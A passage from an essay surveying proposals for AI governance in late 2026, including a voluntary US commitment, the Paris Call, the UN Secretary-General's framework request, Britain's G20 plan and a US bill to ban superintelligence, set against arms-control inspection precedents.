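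American proposals differ in how much they would require. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, suggested an industry-backed body under federal oversight that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on state laws, with a stronger federal institute for AI safety. In October 2026, the White House and leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

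*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as organisations, whatever models they build. This avoids much of the trouble with compute limits, because a company can't escape the rules by training its next model more efficiently. However, it would miss a small developer who modified a published model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026) proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and report important changes within four business days. An international inspectorate could use such reports as the IAEA uses national declarations, although three months is a long time between reports if the research is accelerating.

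Scientific panels would address disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member panel on AI. In the game between Washington and Beijing, the case for a pause depends heavily on whether leaders think the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 15%, so a panel that both governments trusted could matter a good deal. But it would have only the evidence that companies chose to release. Existing inspectorates have the same problem. As Tech Policy Press points out, the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations.

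### The diplomacy of late 2026

The US government has opposed the strongest treaty proposals. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes this as a reversal of their positions two years earlier.

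On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The warnings could help because governments now often learn of incidents late. But the signatories decide when testing is appropriate, and they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

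On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Unlike the Paris signatories, he wants every country to take part and has set a deadline. He also wants independent oversight, which could eventually mean an inspectorate. Governments have not yet agreed what it would oversee, and a year is very short compared with the roughly twelve years it took to negotiate the CWC.

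A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the prime minister's office. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a better forum than the Paris group for reaching the countries that matter most. The plan's disclosures and independent checks resemble the declarations and audits of a safeguards system, but Britain has not proposed a compute limit, a right to enter suspected sites or a penalty.

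Only one of these four initiatives, an American bill, contains a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal department to regulate AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which overlaps with MIRI's research ban.

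The bill has not become law, and it would bind only developers under American jurisdiction. It resembles the national laws that the CWC requires its members to pass, but no convention requires other countries to pass similar ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Scher and colleagues drafted treaty articles so that leaders would have measures ready to negotiate if they decided to act. Having a draft might save a lot of time, since the IAEA's members took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol.
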